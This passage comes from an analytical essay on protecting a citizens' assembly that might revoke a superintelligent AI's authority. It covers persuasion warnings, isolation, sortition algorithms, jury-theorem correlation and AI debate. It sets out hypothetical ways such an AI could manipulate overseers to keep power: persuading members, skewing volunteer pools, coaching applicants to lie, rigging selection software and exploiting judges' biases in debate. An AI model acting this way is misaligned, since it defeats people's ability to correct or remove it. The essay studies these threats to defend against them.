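Without a warning, participants' attitudes moved 8.4 points towards the model's side on a 0–100 scale. The warning reduced this movement by 48 per cent, give or take about 11 percentage points. A longer warning that also disclosed the model's side was not measurably better. Participants' general trust in generative AI did not fall significantly, so the warning seems to have made them wary of this kind of conversation rather than of AI as a whole.

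The 48 per cent figure is less precise than it looks. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the results in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced movement by 2.1 points, about a quarter of 8.4. The two averages weight the topics differently and don't contradict each other, but an assembly should not count on halving the AI's influence. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and participants gave their final answers right after the conversation.

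A warning may also weaken honest arguments. Orchinik and Rand call for research on making people more discerning rather than more sceptical in general, and their experiments do not distinguish these effects. If the AI truthfully tells members that three states would rearm without it, and the warning leads them to discount this by half, they could wrongly revoke its authority. A superintelligence would also know the warning's wording in advance. It could agree with the warning and invite members to check its claims, having made only claims that would pass.

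### Influence that members bring with them

Even perfect isolation would start too late to prevent the AI's earlier influence on members. They have lived under it for years, and it may have taught their children or helped choose the news they read. Suppose that members' average support for revocation would be 60 on a scale from 0 to 100 without any influence from the AI, that years under the AI have lowered it by 12 points, and that a score above 50 leads to revocation. Perfect isolation would leave support at 48, too low for revocation. Unrestricted conversations with the AI during the assembly would lower it by another 8.4 points, the shift in the warning experiments, and a warning would reduce that drop to 4.4 points. The 60 and the 12 are invented, and the 8.4 is a rough guide because Orchinik and Rand did not compare it with a group that had no persuasive conversation.

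| Condition | Absorbed earlier | Added during the assembly | Final support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free access, no warning | −12 | −8.4 | 39.6 |
| Free access, with warning | −12 | −4.4 | 43.6 |
| Complete isolation | −12 | 0 | 48.0 |
| No AI influence at any time | 0 | 0 | 60.0 |

Completely isolating the assembly raises support for revocation by 8.4 points compared with free access to AI-generated information, but the assembly still keeps the AI in power. Stricter isolation would not help, because the remaining 12 points come from the AI's influence on members before isolation began.

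Time might reduce them. In the *Levers* experiments, about 40 per cent of the effect of a conversation remained after a month. If the 12 points faded at the same rate, a month of isolation before the vote would leave 4.8 of them, and support would rise to 55.2, enough for revocation. This is a reason to put the vote at the end of a long isolation. But the participants in those experiments had spent a few minutes with an AI and then gone back to ordinary life. Beliefs that someone has held for ten years, and that their friends share, are likely to fade much more slowly.

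It is also unclear how much of the 12 points the assembly should remove. If the AI has governed well, some of its support comes from experience, which is a good reason to let it keep its authority. The organisers could try to recruit people who have had little contact with it, as courts look for jurors who know nothing about a case, but such people would be unusual in other ways, and some would have avoided the AI because they already disliked it. Separating experience from manipulation would require an audit to trace the AI's influence before the lottery.

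### Evidence and witnesses from the AI's world

The briefing has a similar weakness, because the evidence that the closed laboratories were dangerous may come from the AI's own sensors. Even if the members read nothing the AI wrote, they could still be relying on its measurements. The AI would have chosen what to measure, even if all the measurements were accurate.

The remedy is to collect other evidence before anyone needs it. Human inspectors could visit a random selection of sites with their own instruments, and states could keep sealed copies of the raw measurements for later comparison. Records from before the grant would give the assembly a baseline for the AI's performance. If nobody has done this by the time a majority wants revocation, members will have to either give up strict isolation and use the AI's evidence or decide with very little evidence.

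Witnesses can also bring the AI's arguments to the assembly. A weapons scientist who has consulted the AI every day for ten years may defend it sincerely and in her own words. Members can question her to find out whether she understands an argument, but they can't always find out where she got it, and she may no longer know herself. The AI's rivals can reach the assembly through witnesses in the same way. Excluding everyone who has relied on an AI would exclude most experts.

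Even so, when a human witness delivers the AI's arguments, the AI cannot present more of them than a person could in the same time. It also cannot adjust an argument when a member looks doubtful, unless it predicted the doubt and prepared the witness for it.

### Christiano and Dai on protected deliberation

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a much larger version of the same idea. He wants to separate deliberation, in which people work out what they want and settle their disagreements, from competition, which includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. People could pause competition until they had finished thinking, but every rival would have to stop at once. Christiano would instead let AI systems compete on people's behalf while the people think at their own pace. If the systems protect them well enough, people's conclusions should not depend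 much on who is winning.

Christiano regards persuasion as a weak point in this plan. Deliberating together lets people learn from one another but also mislead one another. He suggests that groups could deliberate separately for a long time, or agree early on not to manipulate each other, and he expects the result to be messy. He also thinks competition is a useful check, because a community that reasons badly usually loses ground to communities with more accurate views. Isolating a community to prevent manipulation would also protect its mistakes from that competition.

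Wei Dai, whose comments inspired much of Christiano's discussion of persuasion, takes this last worry further. He suggests that people may have learned to reason as well as they do only because competition rewarded it. He says the intellectual standards of the European Enlightenment spread largely through conquest, or because other societies feared conquest or wanted the same standard of living. Without that pressure, intellectual standards might drift as fashions do, and Dai asks what would bring people back once they had talked themselves into a bad idea. Christiano replies that he sees little evidence for such a permanent decline. Dai agrees that direct evidence is hard to get, but thinks recent political discussion already shows severe decline.

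Dai thinks we could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value through failures of deliberation. Christiano guesses the loss at about 20 per cent, half of it from mistakes that the wisest people alive today could avoid. Neither derives these numbers from data, so they mainly show how much the two disagree.

Dai's concern applies less to an assembly that meets for a month, because members arrive with their own habits of reasoning, which are unlikely to change much in that time. But a closed group can still settle on a factual mistake that an outsider would have corrected, and members may trust the mistake more because everyone around them shares it. The assembly could exchange written questions and answers with outside human experts, but this would create another way to influence its members.

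Christiano's plan is also harder to apply to a revocation because it relies on AI systems to protect people while they think, and the system most capable of protecting them is the one under review. A rival's system would have its own interest in the verdict. People would therefore have to guard the assembly themselves, which is feasible for a hundred members in one building but not for a whole society.

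According to one reply to Christiano, if persuasion becomes powerful enough, small groups whose members trust each other could still think clearly but would be unable to convince anyone else. An assembly might emerge from a month of isolation having decided to revoke the AI's authority, and find that the AI had spent the month explaining to the public why this would be a disaster. The public might then believe the members were wrong, even if the precommitment made their verdict binding.

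### AI help inside the assembly

Excluding AI also means giving up its help. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position* that AI systems should support democratic deliberation by summarising thousands of contributions, translating between languages, and helping people say what they mean. An assembly that represents humanity would need translation into dozens of languages, and its members would have to read a lot of technical evidence.

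Some forms of AI help seem not to change people's opinions. Enríquez and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI suggested ways to rephrase messages in political conversations, which improved mutual understanding without shifting participants' policy views. In another experiment, an AI asked people to explain the reasons for their views without giving them any new information. Their positions became less extreme, and they felt no less in control. This second method seems only partly suited to a revocation decision, because moving people towards the middle could turn a justified majority into a tie.

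Enríquez and colleagues also list serious risks. AI summaries tend to underrepresent minority views and change with the order of the contributions. Chatbots that agree with people make them more extreme and more certain, and people regard those chatbots as unbiased. The paper proposes keeping AI at a distance from formal democratic decisions and using it mainly in wider public discussion. A binding revocation is among the most formal of decisions, so even this case for AI help gives little support for using AI in the assembly's deliberations.

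The case for excluding an AI helper is stronger here than in an ordinary assembly because the helper may not be independent of the AI under review, which may have trained it, supplied its training data or maintained the computers it runs on. Parisi and colleagues found that a facilitator could shift a group's decision even when nobody had told it to favour a side, so the organisers' good intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

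Translation is the easiest exception to defend. The organisers could use a small model that engineers built and stored before the superintelligence received its authority, run it offline, and have human interpreters check random passages. They could check a summary by asking the people whose contributions it covers whether it represents them fairly. An AI that suggests questions or arguments is much harder to check, because nobody knows what the members would have thought of without it.

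Excluding the AI entirely also creates bias, because human critics could accuse it of hiding data or causing deaths and it would have no chance to reply. A reasonable compromise is to let it submit a written case of fixed length before isolation begins, have people check the facts, and allow written replies to specific accusations, with no live conversation. This would still fail if the AI's best defence were too complicated for any person to follow. Members would then have to ignore a defence that might be correct or trust the AI they were judging.

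## Using several independent, randomly selected bodies

A single isolated assembly can fail because of one hidden phone, one slanted briefing or one corrupt official. The second safeguard is to convene several assemblies, each chosen by lottery and kept separate from the others, so that a manipulator has to succeed more than once. How much this helps depends on whether the lotteries are honest and whether the assemblies would make different mistakes.

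### From invitation to final panel

Because most people decline invitations, organisers usually select a panel in two stages, which Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues describe in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (2021). The organisers first invite thousands of randomly chosen people, of whom between 2 and 5 per cent typically accept. These volunteers form a pool and report their age, gender, education and sometimes their opinion on the issue. A selection algorithm then draws the panel from the pool at random, subject to quotas such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40.

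Many different panels can satisfy the quotas, and algorithms differ in how likely they are to pick each one. In one assembly, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so the average chance of selection was 6.4 per cent. Under an older algorithm, the volunteer least likely to be chosen had a chance of at most 0.03 per cent. Leximin, an algorithm by Flanigan and colleagues, raises the lowest chance as far as the quotas allow, which in this case was 2.6 per cent.

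The public can watch the last step of the random selection. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers prepared 1,000 panels numbered 000 to 999, and lottery machines drew the three digits of the winning panel. Each volunteer could see how many panels they were on, and so check their chance of being selected.

### What the lottery protects against

A lottery stops organisers from choosing members they expect to agree with them. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly shows how much suspicion even a small departure from random selection can cause. As The Irish Times reported, one recruiter filled seven vacancies in December 2017 and January 2018 by phoning people he had found through friends and family, when he should have called at randomly chosen homes. The seven had already voted at a weekend meeting when the chair found out, according to the Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of members*. An audit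 found no other recruiter was involved. Opponents of abortion said the affair put a "question mark" over the planned abortion referendum, according to the Irish Examiner's *Citizens' Assembly chair rejects criticism of 8th report* (2018), although the seven had joined months after the assembly finished its work on abortion.

All seven were replacements, which suggests that a revocation assembly should choose its substitutes in the original public lottery. Otherwise, someone could persuade members who oppose them to withdraw and then influence who takes their seats. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2026) studies a related precaution, choosing a panel that will still be representative after some members drop out.

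Randomness also makes bribery harder, because nobody knows in advance whom to bribe. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) presents an algorithm that makes the result as unpredictable as the quotas permit, by giving every valid panel the same chance of selection. Algorithms like Leximin instead choose among only a few panels, so certain volunteers may almost always serve together. The new algorithm gives the same result as drawing names at random until a panel meets the quotas, but avoids the far too many draws this would take. It worked for 78 of the 86 real selection problems on which it was tested.

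Letting the public check the draw can make its result somewhat easier to predict. If the organisers publish 1,000 possible panels a week ahead, even without names, a superintelligence might work out who is on them and start manipulating the people who appear most often. Publishing the list on the day of the draw and isolating the selected people immediately would leave it little time to do this.

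### Attacks on the selection

The AI can influence who volunteers. Suppose the organisers invite 10,000 people, of whom 60 per cent favour revocation, and 3 per cent of each side would normally accept. The pool would contain 180 people who favour revocation and 120 who oppose it. If the AI doubles its supporters' acceptance rate by persuading them that serving is their duty, the 120 become 240. Only 43 per cent of the pool then favours revocation, and a simple lottery would probably produce a panel with a majority against revocation, although nobody has changed their mind.

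A quota for opinion would correct this by reserving 60 of 100 seats for people who favour revocation, but it would also reward lying. Each of the 180 supporters of revocation would have a 33 per cent chance of a seat and each of the 240 opponents only 17 per cent, so an opponent could double her chance by claiming to be a supporter. If 60 opponents did this, they would take about 15 of the reserved seats, leaving only about 45 panel members who really favour revocation.

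In *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (2023), Flanigan, Liang and colleagues give an example in which one false answer raises a volunteer's chance of selection from 8 to 40 per cent. They show that no algorithm can remove the incentive to lie if groups volunteer at different rates and the panel has to represent them accurately. Leximin is especially vulnerable because it raises low chances without limiting high ones, and in the worst case a liar can guarantee herself a seat. An algorithm that keeps the highest chance as low as possible resists lying much better, but it left at least one volunteer with no chance in each of the eight real pools the paper examines.

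Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose a compromise called Goldilocks, which in its main version minimises

(highest chance ÷ average chance) + (average chance ÷ lowest chance)

The first term becomes large if anyone's chance is too high, and the second if anyone's is too low. In real pools, Goldilocks did nearly as well as the best algorithm for each aim. If the pool contains plenty of volunteers of every type, a group of c liars can raise one member's chance by at most an amount roughly proportional to √c/n, where n is the size of the pool, so doubling the pool halves this limit.

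Baharav and Flanigan assume that liars know the algorithm and the composition of the whole pool, and concede that this may seem extremely pessimistic. The assumption is sensible when a superintelligence is coaching the volunteers. A larger pool protects much better against a fixed number of liars than against a fixed share of them. In the example above, liars made up one seventh of the pool and took about one seventh of the panel's seats. An AI that talks to everybody could recruit a similar share of a pool ten times the size.

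Quotas also correct only for the traits the organisers measure. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that representing women and young people in the right proportions doesn't guarantee the right proportion of young women. The same applies to traits nobody thought to ask about, such as how much people rely on the AI.

Compulsory service would deal with most of these problems. If everyone the lottery selected had to serve, as on a jury, the organisers would not need volunteers or quotas, and nobody would gain by giving false answers. A precommitment could include this duty for one rare decision, though weeks of compulsory isolation would be a heavy burden.

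The selection software is another target, because someone who controls it could favour one side without changing any volunteer's chance of selection. Suppose the AI's supporters would hold 45 of 100 seats on average. A corrupt program could prepare 1,000 panels, of which about 880 had 51 supporters and the rest had almost none. The average would still be 45, and volunteers who counted the panels they were on would find nothing wrong, but the AI would have a majority on 88 per cent of the panels. This works like drawing electoral districts so that a minority of voters wins most of the seats. Quotas would limit the manipulation, but an AI with detailed knowledge of people could use traits that the quotas ignore.

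The algorithm by de Azevedo and Gölz offers a defence because the quotas alone determine how likely each panel is, which leaves the programmer nothing to choose. Independent teams could run the published code on their own computers, starting from random digits that officials draw in public, and check that they get the same panels. They would also have to check the population register, since anyone the AI had left off it would never receive an invitation.

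### The jury theorem and its independence condition

A second assembly adds little if it would make the same mistakes as the first, even if every lottery is honest. The usual argument for asking many people is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which applies to majority votes between two options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it assumes that voters are competent, meaning that each is more likely to be right than wrong. It also assumes that they are independent, so that, given the right answer, one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. Under these conditions, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

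Suppose that each of five assemblies has a 0.8 probability of being right, and that a majority of the five decides. Adding the probabilities that exactly three, four or five are right gives:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 0.942

If five assemblies err independently, their majority is right about 94.2 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for one assembly alone. But suppose that a common influence, such as a false report that all of them believe, makes every assembly wrong in 30 per cent of cases. The majority is then right with probability 0.7 × 0.942 ≈ 0.66.

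| Number of assemblies | Chance of a correct majority if independent | With a common influence in 30% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| 11 | 0.99 | 0.69 |

While the common influence affects 30 per cent of cases, adding assemblies cannot raise the figure above 0.70. Halving that rate to 15 per cent would raise the figure for five assemblies to 0.80. Once the organisers have a handful of assemblies, they should therefore focus on removing common influences.

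Shared evidence can be a common influence even if nobody has tampered with it. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that votes are independent only if the truth itself is their latest common cause. In courts and many expert panels, the latest common cause is the evidence everyone has seen. If that evidence is misleading, adding jurors will not correct the error.

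Independence is also in fundamental tension with competence, according to Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) in *Jury Theorems*. Evidence and discussion help voters judge well, but voters who share them also share the errors that result. Members of an assembly share both for weeks, so it makes more sense to count each assembly as one voter than as a hundred independent ones.

The theorem also presupposes that there is a right answer, which Dietrich and Spiekermann call its main metaphysical assumption in a book chapter of the same name. Whether someone manipulated the public is a question of fact, but Revel and Pénigaud's doubts about a collective will make it less clear that humanity has a considered judgement for five assemblies to discover. If it has none, agreement between assemblies shows only that the procedure gives stable results, which is still worth knowing.

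### The effective number of bodies

A standard formula from statistics expresses how much independent information several assemblies provide. For k assemblies whose verdicts have a correlation of r, the effective number is:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r must measure the correlation between the assemblies' verdicts conditional on the right answer, because good assemblies will agree simply by being right, and that agreement is harmless.

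The formula comes from the variance of the average verdict, which measures how much that average would change from one repetition to the next. If each "revoke" counts as 1 and each "retain" as 0, and a single verdict has variance v, the average of k independent verdicts has variance v/k. If every pair of verdicts has a positive correlation r, the variance of the average is v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k, the same as for a smaller number of independent assemblies, k/(1 + (k − 1)r). Five assemblies with r = 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 1.7 independent ones.

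| Correlation r | 3 assemblies | 5 assemblies | 10 assemblies | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |

The upper limit is 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand assemblies would be worth less than two independent ones. The common influence in the jury example produces a slightly higher correlation, about 0.55.

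Nobody could measure r for a revocation, because doing so would require many similar decisions with known right answers. The organisers would have to guess r from how much the assemblies had in common.

### Making the bodies more independent

Planning cells are the nearest precedent for running several bodies on one question. The German sociologist Peter Dienel devised them in the early 1970s. Each cell has about 25 randomly selected people, who work on a public question for several days, mostly in small groups whose membership keeps changing. Organisers usually run several cells with the same question and programme and combine their recommendations in a single citizens' report.

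If the cells agree, the result probably doesn't depend on which 25 people happened to serve or on one dominant member. But because all the cells follow the same programme, a slanted briefing would mislead them all in the same way. Dienel's model therefore guards against accidents within a group better than against an opponent who can influence the programme's writers, so a revocation test would have to vary more than the participants.

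The briefing team is probably the most important thing to vary between assemblies. *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* describes how the French Citizens' Convention for Climate relied on one governance committee, one group of 19 technical experts and three guarantors who oversaw its impartiality. If five revocation assemblies shared one such group of experts, anyone who influenced that group would influence all five assemblies.

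According to *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy*, the Prime Minister also chose the committee's two co-chairs, who then appointed 13 of its other members, which meant that a few early choices determined much of the structure. Separate teams with separate experts would avoid this but would be somewhat less competent, because one team might miss a crucial document. A reasonable compromise is to give every team the same archive of checked records and let each decide what to present and how to explain it, although false records in the archive would still mislead everyone.

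If the assemblies meet in different places, a leak, a local scandal or a corrupt official affects only one of them. If they work in different languages, their members rely on different newspapers and experts. Neither measure does much against the AI itself, which operates everywhere and speaks every language. A single translation system would also expose all the assemblies to a common source of influence again.

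If all five assemblies meet in the same week, one alarming news story can affect them all, but if they meet months apart, later members may hear how earlier ones voted and follow them. The organisers could stagger the meetings and keep each verdict sealed until the last assembly has voted. The leaks from the 2025 conclave show that sworn secrecy can fail, though a shorter interval between meetings would leave less time for leaks.

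### What agreement and disagreement show

People naturally find a unanimous result more convincing than a divided one. That is correct if the assemblies are independent, but it can be wrong if the AI is able to influence them all. Suppose again that the probability of a genuine change of mind is 0.3 before the test and that each assembly is right with probability 0.8. Suppose also that in 30 per cent of cases the AI gets all five assemblies to vote "retain", whatever people really think. Bayes' theorem then gives the chance that a "retain" result conceals a genuine change of mind:

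| Result | If the assemblies are independent | If the AI controls all five in 30% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 for "retain" | 0.04% | 20% |
| 4–1 for "retain" | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3–2 for "retain" | 10% | 10% |

With the common influence, a unanimous "retain" is less trustworthy than a vote of three to two, because the AI's control would produce unanimity, and even one dissenting assembly shows that it did not control all five. The influence does not weaken a unanimous "revoke" in this example, since the AI only pushes assemblies toward "retain". That result would also be suspect if rivals could reach all five assemblies.

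This reasoning assumes that a superintelligence would influence either every assembly or none. If it knew how people would interpret the result, it could leave one assembly alone and accept a four-to-one split, so disagreement among the assemblies would not rule out manipulation.

Assemblies can also disagree for reasons other than manipulation. One near the closed laboratories might care more about lost jobs, and another might have had a better briefing. The organisers should compare what the assemblies heard before treating the minority as mistaken. They would learn more from this comparison if they had deliberately given the assemblies different exposure to the AI.

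### Whether lotteries resist manipulation

People can share the population's interests and still believe something false about how to serve them. Some supporters of sortition claim that random selection is uniquely resistant to manipulation because a random sample has the same interests as the population, while elected politicians have careers to protect and donors to please. This is a good argument about interests, but it doesn't cover false beliefs.

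In an article, Archon Fung and Lawrence Lessig imagine a machine called Clogger that targets each voter individually to win an election. The sortition blog *Equality by Lot* discusses the article in a post titled *Fung and Lessig*. In the comments, one reader asks why citizens chosen by lot would be any less open to such targeting. Another answers that they can examine evidence and deliberate largely in person. Commenters then discuss who decides what counts as evidence, which choosing members by lot does not settle.

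After the draw, an assembly is easier to manipulate than an electorate. If each of the five assemblies has 100 members and favours revocation 60–40, the AI could reverse one by changing 11 minds, and three by changing 33. Reversing the same majority among 100 million voters would require changing more than 10 million minds. Using five assemblies instead of one triples the number of people the AI must persuade, but 33 is still very few. The lottery's protection at this stage depends on how quickly and completely the organisers can isolate the people it selects.

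How well random selection protects against manipulation before the draw depends on how hard it is to influence each person. A briber can't afford to pay everyone who might serve, so hiding the names until the last moment is a real obstacle. It is a weak obstacle to an AI that already talks to everyone, because the AI can try to influence them all without knowing who will be selected.

Lotteries have a clear advantage over appointing or electing the deciders, although the claim that they are uniquely resistant to manipulation is too strong. Members of an appointed panel could owe their seats to the AI or its rivals, and candidates for election would have to campaign in media that the AI may influence. An honest lottery prevents anyone from choosing the deciders, but it can't remove the influence that members bring with them, which would be much the same in all five assemblies.

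## Giving each side an adversarial advocate

Even with lotteries and isolation, an assembly's members must judge arguments they may be unable to check. The third safeguard assigns one advocate to argue for revocation and another to argue for retention, to help members find flaws in the arguments they hear. The idea comes from research on supervising AI. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that people could oversee systems that know more than they do through debate, in which two advocates argue before a less capable judge.

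### A single line of argument

Both advocates first state their answers to a question. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one advocate's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues' proposal depends on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, each advocate does best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible.

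Suppose the advocate for retention tells an assembly that a laboratory had been making nerve agents before it was closed. Her opponent replies that human inspectors found only pesticides in their samples. She answers that the samples came from another building, and he produces the inspectors' signed map, which shows that they came from the laboratory. The full case for the closure may contain thousands of claims, but each advocate attacks the other's weakest point, so the debate narrows to one dispute and the members only have to read a map.

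For this to work, an advocate must lose the debate if one of her claims is refuted, even if her other claims stand. Otherwise, she could make forty claims and lose only the few that her opponent had time to answer. Irving and colleagues concede that judges may find this rule unnatural. The rule is also hard to apply to arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence, so they suggest that advocates state their confidence in each point and lose only if they overstate it.

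### The analogy with interactive proofs

In computer science, an interactive proof lets a verifier with little computing power check the claims of a far more powerful prover, who may be lying. Debate adds a second prover who gains by exposing the first one's lies. Irving and colleagues use a counting problem to show how little work this leaves the verifier.

Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion). She must also say how many lie in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to a half she got wrong. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 40 splits, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

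More generally, let H be a quick procedure that the judge uses to decide a debate about a question q. If Alice makes one statement x and Bob makes one reply y, Alice can be sure of winning when:

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further statement in the debate adds another "there is" or "for every". A judge who hears only one speaker can settle problems in NP, the class of problems whose answers come with a proof that can be checked quickly. With enough rounds and perfect players, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, which includes all problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

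Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy. It assumes that the judge gets the last step right and that nobody can fake the evidence, since debating whether a coin landed heads is pointless if the judge never sees the coin. It also assumes that the honest advocate can find the false half each time, which in the original theory could take a number of computing steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, which grows far more slowly, even if the liar uses exponentially many. These protocols make the honest advocate's work feasible, but they don't help a judge who misreads the map.

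### Experiments with human judges

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Michael and colleagues in 2023, and Khan and colleagues in 2024, had more success when the advocates could read a text that the judge could not. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that when the advocates had no such private information, debate did not consistently help AI judges do better than they did by answering directly. A revocation resembles the successful cases because the AI knows much that the members do not. However, advocates in such experiments could often cite quotations that the judge knew to be genuine, and an assembly might have nothing as reliable.

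*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) tested debate on ten topics in science and technology, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate about them, and chose again. Two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote each debate, and each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Other participants had a consultancy, in which they could question a single adviser that argued for one answer.

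Among the 92 people who read a debate, the share who chose the right statement rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. About 21 per cent of them switched from wrong to right, and 4 per cent from right to wrong. The 80 people in the consultancy, who had a single adviser, did not become more accurate, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

These results are encouraging but fragile. The debate group started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, which left it more room to improve. With 92 judges, the final figure has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten points, so it could still be no better than guessing. Much of the gain came from people who began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Their accuracy rose from 20.0 to 44.4 per cent, so more than half were still wrong after the debate.

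Carro and colleagues also sorted judges who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right in 62.5 per cent of the 72 groups. Weighting votes by the judges' confidence raised this to 65.3 per cent, a difference of only two groups. In the experiments that supplied these judges, about 59 per cent of individuals were right after a debate. If three such judges made mistakes independently, their majority would be right about 63 per cent of the time, so simple voting did roughly as well as the jury theorem predicts. In a separate test, people discussed the debate in small groups before deciding, and their accuracy hardly changed.

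A more worrying result comes from panels of AI judges. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that alone had the right answer gave it up in 25.8 per cent of cases, while a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it in 17.7 per cent. Panels of mixed models showed the opposite pattern, though the difference between mixed and identical panels was statistically clear only with seven judges. Human groups may behave differently, but an assembly could still protect a correct minority with little effort by recording a private vote before members discuss the debate.

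People have stronger opinions about a government than about supersonic aircraft. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on a subject that also provokes strong opinions, COVID-19, with 34 judges who held mainstream beliefs about it and 34 sceptics. Each judged several factual claims about the disease, either with two AI advocates arguing opposite sides or with one consultant, who defended the right answer half the time. Judges could question the advocates, who had to cite sources.

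| Experiment and procedure | Judgments | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges but only 4.7 points for sceptics, which could be due to chance. The danger of a single adviser was clearest among judges who started with the right answer and heard a consultant argue for the wrong one. They kept the right answer only 49 per cent of the time.

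### Arguments too long to check

*Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, a forum post from December 2020, discusses one way a debate can fail. A dishonest advocate builds an argument with so many steps that neither side can tell which one is wrong. The honest advocate may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to identify the error.

Suppose that the advocate for retention predicts a war from a chain of 1,000 steps, each of which is 99.9 per cent likely to hold. Her opponent can't credibly attack any one of them. But if the steps are independent and the conclusion needs them all, its probability is only:

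0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a remedy. One advocate, the prover, divides a claim into steps. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each step and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover can dispute an estimate, and the debate then moves to that step. In the example, the estimator could accept every step as probable without accepting the war.

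The method's guarantee covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions change little when the estimates change slightly. The argument for war is unstable, because raising the probability of each step from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent raises the probability of the conclusion from 0.37 to 0.90. No assembly could tell 99.9 from 99.99 per cent, and a forecast that depends on such a difference should not decide a revocation, whichever side it favours. Irving and colleagues suggest that judges reward an advocate who admits that a question is too hard to settle and successfully defends that admission. The assembly could then record the claim as unproven and decide without it.

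### Advocates who exploit the judges

Even a short, checkable argument can mislead people if its style affects them more than its content. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most debates, one side either repeated its strongest framing early, padded its speeches, used jargon or committed logical fallacies. The researchers assigned these rhetorical tricks to the truthful side in some of those debates and to the other side in the rest.

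The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The experiment was too small to establish the effect of any single trick. It may also overstate how well such tricks usually work, because the researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge. But a superintelligence would also test its arguments and discard the weak ones, and it could tailor the rest to the members.

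Only 30 per cent of participants could say which side had used a trick. Those who could were less likely to choose that side, which suggests that recognising a trick helps people resist it. Speaking order mattered even more, with participants right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. To avoid this, both advocates could submit each round in writing at the same time, or several assemblies could hear them in different orders.

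In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata call exploiting judges' systematic errors "judge hacking". According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues argue that such errors could let a dishonest advocate win, and that a jury of diverse judges may reduce the risk. Diversity helps if a trick that works on engineers fails on nurses, but not if it works on almost everyone. They also stress the worst case. A jury that is right about most claims is not safe if an advocate can steer the debate towards the few it gets wrong.

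Better instructions may also help. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, participants who explained their choice by physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who gave other reasons. People who reason well may be more likely to notice physical evidence, so telling everyone to look for it might not have the same effect. But asking members to write down the evidence for each claim and the best reply to it before they vote would take little effort.

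### Advocates of unequal ability

The theory compares equally skilled advocates. A much more skilled advocate may win with the worse case. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had four AI models debate each other on 145 moral and opinion questions, with a weaker model as judge. Each model argued both sides, yet the strongest, OpenAI's o3, had a win rate above 70 per cent.

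A simple calculation shows how skill can cancel out the advantage of telling the truth. Suppose that the truthful side wins 70 per cent of debates between equals, which is odds of 7 to 3. Suppose also that the AI would beat a human advocate in 90 per cent of debates in which neither had the better case, so the human's odds are 1 to 9. Under the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, the odds multiply:

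7/3 × 1/9 = 7/27

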